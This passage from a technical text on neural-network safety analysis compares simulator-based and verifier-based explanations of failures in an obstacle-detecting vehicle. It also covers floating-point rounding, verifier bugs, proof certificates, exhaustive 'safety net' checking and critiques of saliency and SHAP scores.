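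A poor estimate in the first three steps slows the program but can't make the result wrong, because the last two steps test every candidate in the simulator. The program always finds an explanation as long as removing all the obstacles prevents the crash. In the experiments, the obstacle that the car hit had to stay in place, so this condition held only if the car could get past that obstacle with all the others removed.

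Yaacov and colleagues used two driving simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, each with its own neural controller. They collected 100 crashes on each of 12 LiteRacer tracks and three MetaDrive tracks, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. For comparison, an exhaustive search tried all sets in order of size. The table gives the average number of simulation runs for some of the tracks.

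| Track | Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided by responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, lane shifts, long and wide | 15 | 161 | 52 |
| LiteRacer, sine curve, short and narrow | 19 | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 18 | 2,047 | 1,607 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 340 | 324 |

The guided search needed fewer runs in every setting, but the saving ranged from 5% to 78%. It was generally smaller in MetaDrive, where the ranking sometimes saved barely more than the 50 runs it required. The smaller saving matters in practice because realistic simulators are usually slower.

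They also tested whether the explanations help find a small change that avoids the crash. The program used a third of its 400 allowed runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, an earlier program that learns from simulated runs where to look for a safe scene.

In LiteRacer, the new method and random changes both avoided the crash in 100% of cases, but the new method's scenes stayed closer to the original. In MetaDrive, the new method also succeeded most often. On the mixed track with 19 obstacles, its scenes were an average distance of 0.13 from the original, compared with 0.22 for DeCaF and 0.29 for random changes. An engineer can learn more from a small change, because fewer differences could be responsible for the better outcome.

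In these definitions, a removal counts as avoiding the crash even if the car then hits something else, because the program treats crashes into different obstacles as different outcomes. Before using a necessary explanation to plan a repair, the engineer should check that the car completes the track.

### Which question each explanation answers

Explanations from a simulator differ from those of a verifier in two ways. First, a verifier's sufficient explanation holds for all values of the other features within the input region. Yaacov and colleagues instead remove the other obstacles, so they have tested the crash with obstacles 3, 5 and 6 on an otherwise empty track, but not with other obstacles in new positions. Second, the simulator's evidence is a set of runs, each covering one scene, rather than a proof over a region. The results apply to the real vehicle only as far as the simulator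 is realistic.

| Explanation | Other features or obstacles | Evidence | Question in the hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, from a verifier | Vary within the region | Proof | Under what conditions is the network certain to fail? |
| Contrastive, from a verifier | Keep their recorded values | One failing or corrected input | Which change causes or corrects the error? |
| Sufficient, from a simulator | Removed | Simulation runs | What does a test need to reproduce the crash? |
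| Necessary, from a simulator | Stay in place | Simulation runs | What would have to change to avoid the crash? |

Suppose the tunnel vehicle hits a rock in a simulated scene with dust, a parked trolley and a wet rail. If removing the dust alone prevents the crash, the engineer can consider dust extraction or a lower speed limit in dusty sections. The run doesn't show which component went wrong, though. The detector may have missed the rock in the dust, or found it too late for the vehicle to stop on the wet rail. To find out, the engineer can replay the recorded images and check when a detection box first covered the rock. If no box did, dust is a candidate triggering condition, and the engineer can use VX-CODE on those images to look for the areas that prevented detection.

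## Checking that the guarantee covers the system in use

A proof applies to one network, stored as a file of weights, and to one input region. The tunnel vehicle's computer runs a program built from that file, and the program processes whatever the camera records. If the program or the images differ from what the verifier examined, the hazard analysis can be wrong even though the proof is correct.

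### Rounding on the vehicle's computer

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, usually in a 32-bit floating-point format, and rounds after every operation. In this format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. With 64-bit numbers it comes out as 1, the correct answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use this example in *No Soundness in the Real World* and show that the order of the additions matters too. If the computer subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1, it gets the correct answer in either format. The order can change with the processor, the software library or the batch size (the number of images the network handles at once).

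*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), an early demonstration, presents adversarial images for networks that a verifier had reported as robust. The networks classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the size of this problem in three image networks that nobody had tampered with. The program under test certifies an image if the highest score leads every other score by more than L · ε, where ε limits the overall distance between two images and L limits how fast the lead can shrink with that distance. The program calculates exactly, and its developers had formally verified it. Murray still found certified images with a neighbour within ε that the 32-bit network put in another class, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2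 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit numbers, which some vehicle hardware uses to save time, such pairs appeared at values up to 9 × 10⁻³. At the ε the developers used, 0.3 for digits, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate.

Murray then altered the digit network's parameters so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold, while the calculation in exact arithmetic stayed practically the same. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, and for 24 of them Murray found a neighbouring image that the network classified differently. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

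Szász and colleagues added hidden components to a digit-recognition network. The components reacted to the number format or the order of addition, so accuracy was 98.11% on some computers and 0.11% on others. One version of the network failed on a graphics processor when it processed images one at a time, but worked on the same processor with batches of ten. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the four kinds of hidden component.

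These networks were sabotaged, so they matter most to an engineer who gets a network from outside the company. But rounding could also affect explanations of a network that nobody has tampered with. The deletion algorithm frees pixels until it can free no more, so the lead of "clear" over "obstacle" may be barely above zero at its lowest point in the final region. The lead is often much larger in an ordinary robustness proof. A simple precaution is to require a minimum lead in every query. If rounding can shift the difference between the two scores by at most 0.001 anywhere in the region, a proven lead of more than 0.001 is enough. This requirement may make the explanation slightly larger.

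Murray gives a method for calculating such a limit on the rounding error for fully connected networks. The limit covers every image within ε and takes milliseconds per image to calculate. The method rejected all the certificates that the searches had refuted. It assumes standard rounding rules, so the engineer has to confirm that the vehicle's processor follows them.

Another approach is to verify the program code instead of the mathematical network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so this approach isn't practical yet. Manino and colleagues also point out that the usual file formats for exchanging networks omit details such as the order of operations.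 The engineer should therefore record the number format, library, processor and batch size with each proof, and keep them fixed on the vehicle.

### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program written for speed, and it can contain bugs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods don't find. A verifier that reports a proof where a counterexample was planted must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including Marabou, which VeriX and the runway classifier study both used.

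Comparing the results of several verifiers doesn't always expose such errors. In a 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every case in one set of image networks, and no other program found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The 2025 competition included a version of the planted test in which every case has a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). An engineer can run the same test on the exact version of the verifier used for the hazard analysis, though a verifier that passes may still have other bugs.

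Proof certificates are stronger evidence because they record the verifier's reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added them to Marabou. Each certificate contains a tree of cases, with one branch for each state of a neuron that the verifier split, and a list of multipliers for each final case. The multipliers come from Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that any contradictory set of linear inequalities can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added up to give a plainly false statement.

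The neuron with two pixels, p between 0.5 and 0.7 and q between 0.4 and 0.6, can serve as an example. The margin of "clear" over "obstacle" was p − 2h, where h = max(0, p − q). To prove that this margin is always positive, the verifier assumes that it is 0 or less and derives a contradiction in both cases:

- **p is at least q.** The margin is 2q − p. Multiplying q ≥ 0.4 by 2 and subtracting p ≤ 0.7 gives 2q − p ≥ 0.1, which contradicts the assumption. The multipliers are 2 and 1.
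- **p is less than q.** The margin is p, and p ≥ 0.5 contradicts the assumption directly. The multiplier is 1.

The checking program confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and repeats the sums. It doesn't have to do the difficult part of the verifier's work, which is searching for the cases and the multipliers.

Certificates take up a lot of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Marabou on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only 300 neurons each. The average certificate contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, and 57 queries ran out of memory. Removing steps that the proofs didn't need reduced the average to about 53,000 and the checking time from 66 to 8 seconds. This made verification 11% slower, but only 11 queries still ran out of memory, while another 21 ran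 out of time.

The checking program can have errors too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it also rounds numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a checker that calculates exactly and proved its central part correct. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, it took 106 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the original checker. That is slow, but a hazard analysis may depend on only a few dozen proofs. If a check fails, the certificate may be flawed even though the verifier's claim is true, so the engineer should treat the result as undecided.

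A sufficient explanation needs far fewer certificates than queries because its guarantee depends only on the last successful query, in which all the freed pixels vary together. That query needs one certificate, or one per competing class. The engineer can check the pixels still held fixed by running the network on the saved counterexamples.

### Inputs that can't occur, and inputs left out

The region may be wrong even if the verifier is right. For the rock that the four-feature classifier missed, adding the constraint that glare always lowers contrast shortened the explanations {glare, low contrast} and {glare, still} to {glare}. An engineer who used the longer explanations would have looked for a second cause that wasn't needed.

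Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give the general definition. Let C(x) mean that the input x satisfies all the constraints. A set of features X forces the output if

∀x ∈ R: C(x) ∧ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

Cooper and Amgoud prove that every sufficient explanation computed without constraints contains one computed with them, just as both of the longer sets contain {glare}. An unusually long explanation can therefore be a sign that the region includes impossible inputs. Another sign is a contrastive explanation whose counterexample could not appear in a real photograph.

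Constraints can also add unnecessary explanations. If one feature always accompanies another, it can appear in an explanation even though the classifier doesn't use it. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier uses a single feature, which is 1 exactly when enough of the others are 1. With 21 features, one output has more than 180,000 sufficient explanations. The one that names this single feature covers every input that the others cover. Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping only the explanations that cover the most inputs, but finding these takes much more computation.

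A false constraint is more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose the classifier correctly detects a small, still, high-contrast obstacle without glare, with a score of 2. Over all 16 inputs, the sufficient explanation of this detection is {high contrast, no glare}. The constraint excludes inputs with both high contrast and glare, so the explanation shrinks to {high contrast}. If the operator later fits a camera that preserves contrast in glare, these excluded inputs can occur. A still, high-contrast obstacle in glare scores at most −1, so the vehicle misses it even though high contrast was sufficient according to the explanation.

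Constraints can come from physics, the sensor's specification or data. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that extracts if-then rules from a dataset, such as the rule that every husband is married. The program can also report which rules an explanation depends on. The engineer needs this list to judge the rules, because a rule with no exceptions in a month of tunnel recordings may have exceptions in winter.

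A region can also leave out inputs that occur in use, as the wildfire requirement left out the faintest fires. No verifier will report this gap, but the engineer can find it by replaying recordings from actual use and calculating what share of the images falls inside any verified region. For images outside those regions, the hazard analysis has to rely on tests.

### What to rerun after a change

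A proof about one version of a network does not cover a retrained version, even if both have the same accuracy. Compressing a network, for instance by removing weights or storing them with fewer bits, also changes the function it computes.

| Change | What remains valid | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or compression | The description of the input region | All proofs and all saved counterexamples |
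| Preprocessing, such as cropping or contrast adjustment | Proofs about the values that enter the network | The translation from camera images to those values, then any proof whose region changes |
| Number format, library, processor or batch size | Proofs about the network in exact arithmetic | The limit on rounding errors, the saved counterexamples and the cases with the smallest margins |
| Camera, lamp or operating domain | Proofs over the old region | The constraints, the comparison with recordings, and proofs for any new inputs |

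Changes to preprocessing are easy to overlook because the network file stays the same. If new software doubles the contrast before the image reaches the network, a region with ε = 0.05 at the network's input covers changes of only 0.025 in the camera image.

An engineer can rerun the proofs without recomputing every explanation. If the retrained network still misses the rock, one query can test whether the old set of pixels is still sufficient. If it is, and the new network still labels every saved counterexample "obstacle", the old explanation is still minimal. If the old set is no longer sufficient, the program has to search again, and the engineer has learned that retraining changed the cause of the miss.

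### Checking every possible input

For some small networks, an engineer can avoid most of these problems by running the network on every input it can receive. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. HCAS recommends turns, and VCAS recommends climbs or descents. For each system, a large table already specifies the correct advice for every combination of measurements, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The networks compress these tables to fit in an aircraft's computer.

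A safety net combines such a network with a small table of its errors:

1. The developers train the network on every entry in the large table.
2. They run it on every entry again and store each input for which its advice is wrong, along with the correct advice.
3. In flight, the software looks in the small table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

| System | Networks | Inputs per network | Correct without the small table | Total size |
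|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 222.8 MiB |

The combined system gives the specified advice for every input in the large table. The original collision-avoidance table needs at least 4 GiB, although it describes a more complete system. The small table is also a complete list of the network's failures on these inputs, so an engineer explaining these failures doesn't have to estimate coverage.

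Running the network directly avoids relying on a verifier, and rounding can't cause an unnoticed error if the check uses the same program and processor as the aircraft. The check is also fast enough to repeat after an update. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation processor, checking all the HCAS inputs would take less than a minute, and checking all the VCAS inputs would take about half an hour.

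The guarantee applies only to the inputs in the table. Real measurements fall between them, and the software rounds each one to the nearest entry. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that used verifiers to prove agreement throughout 304,000 boxes of continuous values, which would cover the measurements between entries. The two systems are much simpler than the real ones. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a realistic version would have about 1.2 billion inputs per network. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that the table's advice is safe.

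The method can't work for camera images. There are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible greyscale images of only 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels, so no computer could check them all. There is also no table of correct answers, since someone would have to decide whether each image shows an obstacle. The method would be better suited to a later part of the tunnel vehicle's software that calculates when to brake from distance, speed and rail condition.

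### A reviewer's checklist

For each formal result in a hazard analysis, a reviewer can go through the following points:

1. Is the verified network file identical to the one on the vehicle?
2. Do the preprocessing, number format, library, processor and batch size match those in the record?
3. Is the proven margin larger than the possible rounding error over the whole region?
4. Does every saved counterexample still produce the recorded output on the vehicle's own computer?
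5. Has an independent program checked a certificate for the proof? If not, has the verifier passed a test with planted counterexamples?
6. Which constraints does the region assume, and what change to the vehicle or tunnel would make them false?
7. What share of the images recorded in use lies inside the region?
8. Does the analysis list "unknown" results separately and treat them as possible failures?

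## Saliency and formal explanations compared as safety evidence

Most of the reviewer's checklist doesn't apply to a saliency map, because the map includes no checkable claim about an input region. Engineers still use saliency methods much more often than they use verifiers, because saliency methods run on networks as large as those in vehicles. Their value for a hazard analysis depends on what the scores measure and how the methods perform when testers already know the right answer.

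### How saliency methods calculate their scores

The simplest saliency method calculates the gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels, but they describe the network only at the recorded image. In the example of the neuron with two pixels, p and q, "clear" led "obstacle" by p − 2h, where h = max(0, p − q), and the recorded values were p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. The gradient of this lead with respect to p is −1 at those values, so darkening p widens the lead. Once p drops below 0.5, the gradient becomes +1, and darkening p further narrows the lead. A verifier has to consider both cases, but a gradient map shows only the −1.

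Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. This layer produces a set of small grids, each of which responds to a learned pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each grid affects the class score on average, multiplies the grid by this weight, adds up all the grids and sets negative sums to zero. If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and values of 4 and 1 in the same cell, that cell scores 0.5 · 4 − 0.2 · 1 = 1.8. The result, often only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, is then stretched over the whole image, so the map is coarse. Areas that lower the score don't appear on it. Grad-CAM never tests what the network would output if the highlighted area looked different.

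LIME does alter the image by hiding random combinations of segments. It runs the network on each altered version and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. If LIME used all 16 inputs of the four-feature classifier with equal weight and counted "obstacle" as 1 and "clear" as 0, the coefficients, which serve as the scores, would be −3/4 for glare and 1/4 each for contrast, motion and size. Size would look as important as contrast, although no change in size could have altered the output for the fallen rock. The classifier also detects a large, moving, high-contrast obstacle in glare, but the formula would give 0.5 for it.

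SHAP adapts a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team. SHAP fixes them at their recorded values one after another and records how much the expected output shifts each time. A feature's score is its average shift over all possible orders. For n features, the score of feature i is

Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all sets S that don't contain i.

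Here v is the value function, and v(S) is usually the average output when the features in S keep their recorded values and the others vary. Four features have only 16 subsets, but 784 pixels have 2⁷⁸⁴, so programs estimate the scores from samples. Sheh, in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, stresses that the estimate is valid only for the input being explained.

Sampling also means that two runs on the same input can produce different scores. According to *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), LIME and SHAP can be expected to disagree even when both work as designed, because they rest on different assumptions. An engineer who gets a different ranking from each can't tell from the rankings which one to use.

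### Exact scores for the fallen rock

The Shapley scores for the four-feature classifier can be calculated without sampling. The missed rock was large and still, had low contrast and lay in glare. If all 16 inputs are equally likely and "obstacle" counts as 1, v(S) is the share of obstacles matching the rock on the features in S that the classifier detects. The calculation for size follows.

| Features already fixed | Share detected | Share detected once size is fixed too | Change | Weight |
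|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 5/8 | +1/8 | 1/4 |
| Contrast | 3/8 | 1/2 | +1/8 | 1/12 |
| Motion | 3/8 | 1/2 | +1/8 | 1/12 |
| Glare | 1/8 | 1/4 | +1/8 | 1/12 |
| Contrast, motion | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/12 |
| Glare with contrast, motion or both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives +1/12. The same calculation gives −5/12 for glare and −1/12 each for contrast and motion. A negative score means the feature pushed the output towards "clear". The four scores add up to −1/2, which is the rock's output of 0 minus the average output of 1/2.

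Glare correctly ranks first. But size has a score of the same magnitude as contrast and motion, although it appears in no sufficient explanation. Its score comes entirely from obstacles that differ from the rock. The last row shows that size makes no difference once glare and either low contrast or stillness have their recorded values. An engineer who keeps every feature with a score of at least 1/12 in magnitude would add size to the triggering condition, even though it is irrelevant. A stricter cut-off would exclude size, but also contrast and motion.

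### Tests with random weights and planted cues

A saliency map that explains a network should change when the network changes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two tests of this requirement, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that hardly depended on the weights or the training data. Such a map may clearly outline a lorry even if the network has learned nothing about lorries.

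The problem persists in newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomly reset the last three layers of VGG16, a standard image network. For one method, SplitLRP, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after the reset was about 1.00. Plain gradient maps changed much more, with similarities between 0.19 and 0.42 on three measures. The paper uses the test only as a supplement because other researchers have found shortcomings in it.

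Some detectors' saliency maps pass the weight-randomization test. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) reports that the maps became meaningless when all the weights were random. When only the later part of the detector had random weights, the maps were very noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. Passing the test meets the minimum requirement that a map depend on the trained weights, but it doesn't show that the highlighted area caused the output.

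Researchers can test whether an explanation method finds the cause of an error by planting a known cause. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added an artificial patch to training images, so that the network learned to rely on the patch more than on the animal. When applied to a test image that the network misclassified, Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the patch because the image didn't contain one. Finding the cause required a different method, which traces an output back to the training images that influenced it most and to the regions within them.

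This matters for missed obstacles. Suppose that most training images of fallen rocks also show a warning cone, and the network learns to rely on the cone. When the network misses a rock without a cone, a heat map can highlight only what is in the image, so it can't show that the cone is missing. A contrastive explanation could in principle identify the pixels where a cone would have changed the output, but only if the input region allows changes large enough to draw one, and the values of ε in most experiments are too small for that.

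Heat maps are much more useful when the cue is in the image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a 2019 program that clusters the heat maps of many images to find the different strategies a network uses. Test accuracy often fails to expose a strategy that relies on a misleading cue, because the test images contain the same cue as the training images. HUDD uses a similar idea to cluster failing images.

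*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that about half of the benign images in one skin cancer collection contain colourful patches, and that networks trained on the collection rely on the patches. Such a network could miss a cancer photographed next to a patch. An engineer could find this fault without a proof. A heat map that highlights the patch would be enough to raise suspicion, and the engineer could confirm it by covering the patch and running the network again.

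Saliency maps can also show only part of a cause, as when D-RISE highlighted the planted marker but not the aeroplane. An engineer using that map would find the fault but would be misled about what the detector needs to detect an aeroplane.

### What identical scores can hide

Shapley scores have mathematical limits that better sampling can't remove. Suppose there are three features, with v({1}) = 1 and v({2, 3}) = 1, while every other set, including all three features together, has the value 0. All three Shapley scores are then 0, the same as for three useless features, because each feature's gains and losses cancel out.

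*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, with three or more features, changing the value function can leave every Shapley score the same but change which order of adding the features raises the value fastest. An engineer therefore can't rely on the scores to decide which feature to restore first. The paper also cites two negative results from 2024, one on choosing the set of features with the highest value and the other on telling apart functions that behave differently near the input.

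These theorems rule out certain guarantees for arbitrary functions. Feature scores may still be right for a particular network. However, *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the methods demonstrably work in simple settings where people hardly need an explanation. The available guarantees are of little use for deep networks with many inputs, where people do need an explanation.

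### How often heuristic explanations are sufficient

Some heuristic methods select a set of features instead of scoring them all, so a solver can check directly whether the values of those features guarantee the output. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports such a check of Anchors on boosted trees. A feature set was insufficient if some input had the same values for the selected features but got a different output. Only 3.0% of the sets were insufficient on a loan dataset, compared with 80.5%, 84.4%, 99.4% and 99.7% on four other datasets.

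The check treats every combination of feature values as possible, even those that never occur. Marques-Silva acknowledges that the results were less negative on average when the solver accounted for known relationships between features. Anchors is also designed to find sets that usually preserve the output, so an insufficient set may still be right for most inputs. When Bassan and colleagues allowed only small changes to images, most of the sets Anchors selected still failed the check.

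A more recent test concerns networks that are meant to produce their own explanations. ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes, and presents the best matches as the reason for its classification. It might justify "royal penguin" by a strong match with a royal penguin's beak. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues) describes a second image that matches the beak equally strongly, but that the network would classify as an emperor penguin because it also matches other prototypes.

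In tests on photographs of 200 bird species, the ten best matches in a network with 2,000 prototypes were never enough to guarantee the output. A guarantee required an average of 427 prototypes overall, 306 for correct outputs and 673 for wrong ones. As with VeriX+, the outputs that matter most in a hazard analysis had the longest explanations. The calculation took 0.6 seconds because the last step of the network is a linear formula and needs no solver. The guarantee doesn't cover the part of the network that turns pixels into matches.

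### The case against SHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues have argued since 2023 that SHAP can mislead engineers even if the scores are exact. They call a feature relevant if it is in at least one sufficient explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked for inputs where an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one. They found this for 20% and 17% of the inputs to two published decision trees, and for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs to each of five decision diagrams built from public datasets.

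One of the trees makes a medical diagnosis. For one patient, the output has two sufficient explanations: age with vomiting, and age with the type of area where the patient lives. Petechiae, small spots on the skin, are in neither explanation, yet they get a score of −0.14, while vomiting and area get 0.045 each. A doctor who ranked the features by the absolute value of their scores would put petechiae second, after age, although they could not have changed this diagnosis.

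A smaller example shows how a decisive feature can get no score at all. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two yes/no features and a number as its output:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the last row, feature 1 alone forces the output to be 1. The average output is 0.75 over all rows, 1 if feature 1 is fixed and 1.25 if only feature 2 is fixed. Fixing feature 1 therefore raises the average by 0.25 if it is fixed first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is fixed second. These changes cancel, so feature 1's SHAP score is 0. Feature 2 scores 0.25, although it has no effect on the output while feature 1 is 1. *Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies the same cancellation as a limitation of SHAP scores for single inputs. Létoffé and colleagues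 also construct a continuous model with this fault, so the fault does not depend on abrupt jumps in the output.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) traces the fault to the value function, not to Shapley's formula. The value function is an average, and an average can't represent whether a set of features forces an output. With more than two classes, the average may also be meaningless. If "car" is class 1, "bird" class 2 and "truck" class 3, an even mixture of cars and trucks averages to "bird". Users can avoid this second problem by explaining the score of a single class.

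Their remedy is a value function that equals 1 if fixing a set of features forces the output and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of orders in which fixing it completes a sufficient set. For the fallen rock, glare scores 2/3 because it completes a sufficient set whenever contrast or motion comes before it. Contrast and motion score 1/6 each, and size scores 0. Under this value function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

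Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores, on ten tabular datasets and the MNIST digits. They scored how well the two programs agreed on the five most important features, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The average score ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower dataset to 0.0 on the digits. NuSHAP was faster on the digits, averaging 49 seconds compared with 281 for SHAP.

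The low agreement shows that the two programs measure different things, but not which is more useful for finding faults. Neighbouring pixels in a digit image often carry similar information, so two reasonable methods could easily choose different top five pixels. NuSHAP's tests also fell short of the definition, because they checked whether a set of features forces the output only among sampled inputs. A full check is too slow for complex models. An engineer can use the resulting scores as a better-motivated estimate, but they lack the proof that makes sufficient explanations attractive.

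### What the scores are meant to answer

Defenders of SHAP usually say that it answers a different question. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that users have been led to expect more from it. An influential 2010 paper states that a feature without influence gets a contribution of 0, and most people would take a high score to mean that the feature mattered. Huang and Marques-Silva also show that an irrelevant feature is never part of a minimal set of feature changes that alters the output, so their objection doesn't depend on one definition of "explanation".

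The disputed score for size still contains useful information. It is positive because large obstacles are easier to detect on average, and part of it comes from the table row in which contrast and motion are fixed but glare can vary. That row represents removing the glare, a repair that works only because the rock is large. The engineer therefore has to decide whether to use the scores to explain the failure or to help choose a repair.

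That decision enters the calculation through the value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in methods based on Shapley values, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) notes that it can lead to legitimate or misleading insights. The table gives the rock's scores under four value functions.

| Value function | Glare | Contrast | Motion | Size |
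|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all 16 inputs equally likely | −0.42 | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Average, glare in only 4% of situations | −0.80 | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Comparison with one detected rock | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the set forces the miss, otherwise 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

With a realistic frequency of glare, size gets a larger score than contrast or motion, so more realistic data make the relevance ranking worse. The third row compares the missed rock with a large, still, high-contrast rock without glare. This comparison correctly identifies glare as the reason the classifier missed one rock and detected the other. But the 0 for contrast doesn't mean that contrast is irrelevant to the miss. Huang and Marques-Silva report that comparisons with a fixed reference input produced even more misleading rankings than averages did in their first experiments.

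When features are correlated, analysts must also choose how to vary the missing ones. The original version of SHAP varied them only in ways that fit the fixed features. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), most current software varies them independently, which has a clearer causal interpretation. *We need to explain our explanations* points out that a feature the model never uses can have a significant score or none, depending on this choice. Formal explanations have a similar weakness, since constraints between features can bring an unused feature into a sufficient explanation.

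*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends these methods on the practical ground that, in the author's experience, different methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model, even when features are correlated. The post admits that this evidence is anecdotal. The counterexamples mostly involve small models, because nobody can calculate exact scores for a large camera network. They disprove the claim that an uninfluential feature always scores 0, but they don't show how often SHAP misleads engineers about such a network.

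In a hazard analysis, an engineer therefore shouldn't remove a feature from the list of possible causes just because its SHAP score is low. Using a high score to choose the next test is much safer, since a wrong choice wastes only that test.

### What saliency methods can do that verifiers can't

The strongest argument for saliency is that it scales. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, report that a gradient-based version of SHAP can score hundreds of millions of points in parallel. Engineers have used such scores to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow and to guide a program that controls the flow. By contrast, the largest network in the experiments with sufficient explanations took images of about a thousand pixels. Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and need rigorous tests of their own.

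A gradient map takes about as long as running the network twice, so an engineer can produce one for every failure from a month of driving. LIME and SHAP need many more runs (281 seconds for a digit), but they work with any model the engineer can run, even if the supplier won't disclose the weights, which a verifier needs. For full-size detectors, saliency methods remain the main option.

### Objections to formal explanations

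Soria and colleagues support formal methods but consider pixels the wrong level of explanation for a human reader. They describe saliency maps as interpretable but neither faithful to the model nor sufficient for the output, and formal explanations as faithful and sufficient but not interpretable. This comparison, which leads up to their own method, is somewhat generous to saliency, because people can easily read too much into a map that is simple to look at. Their criticism of pixels is fair. Concepts and prototypes are easier to name, but Soria and colleagues admit that an explanation with 427 prototypes is not readable either.

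A proof that covers only a small radius ε excludes most glare and haze, but a reader who sees the word "proved" may not notice how little it covers. A careful reader is less likely to mistake a heat map for a guarantee, because a heat map has no such precise limit.

Little is known about whether people work better with formal explanations. Apparently no published user study has tested whether safety engineers find more failures with them, so the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which 100 participants responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were larger. In other studies, participants preferred more explanations to too few and strongly favoured visual ones.

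Longer explanations aren't always worse. In *Explainable agency* (2024), participants compared a more abstract explanation with a more complex one and rated the complex one significantly higher in 10 of 18 pairs. Among the details they found helpful was background knowledge that linked pieces of information, for example in a prediction of fog. Extra pixels hardly provide such links, so the finding gives little support to a 500-pixel explanation.

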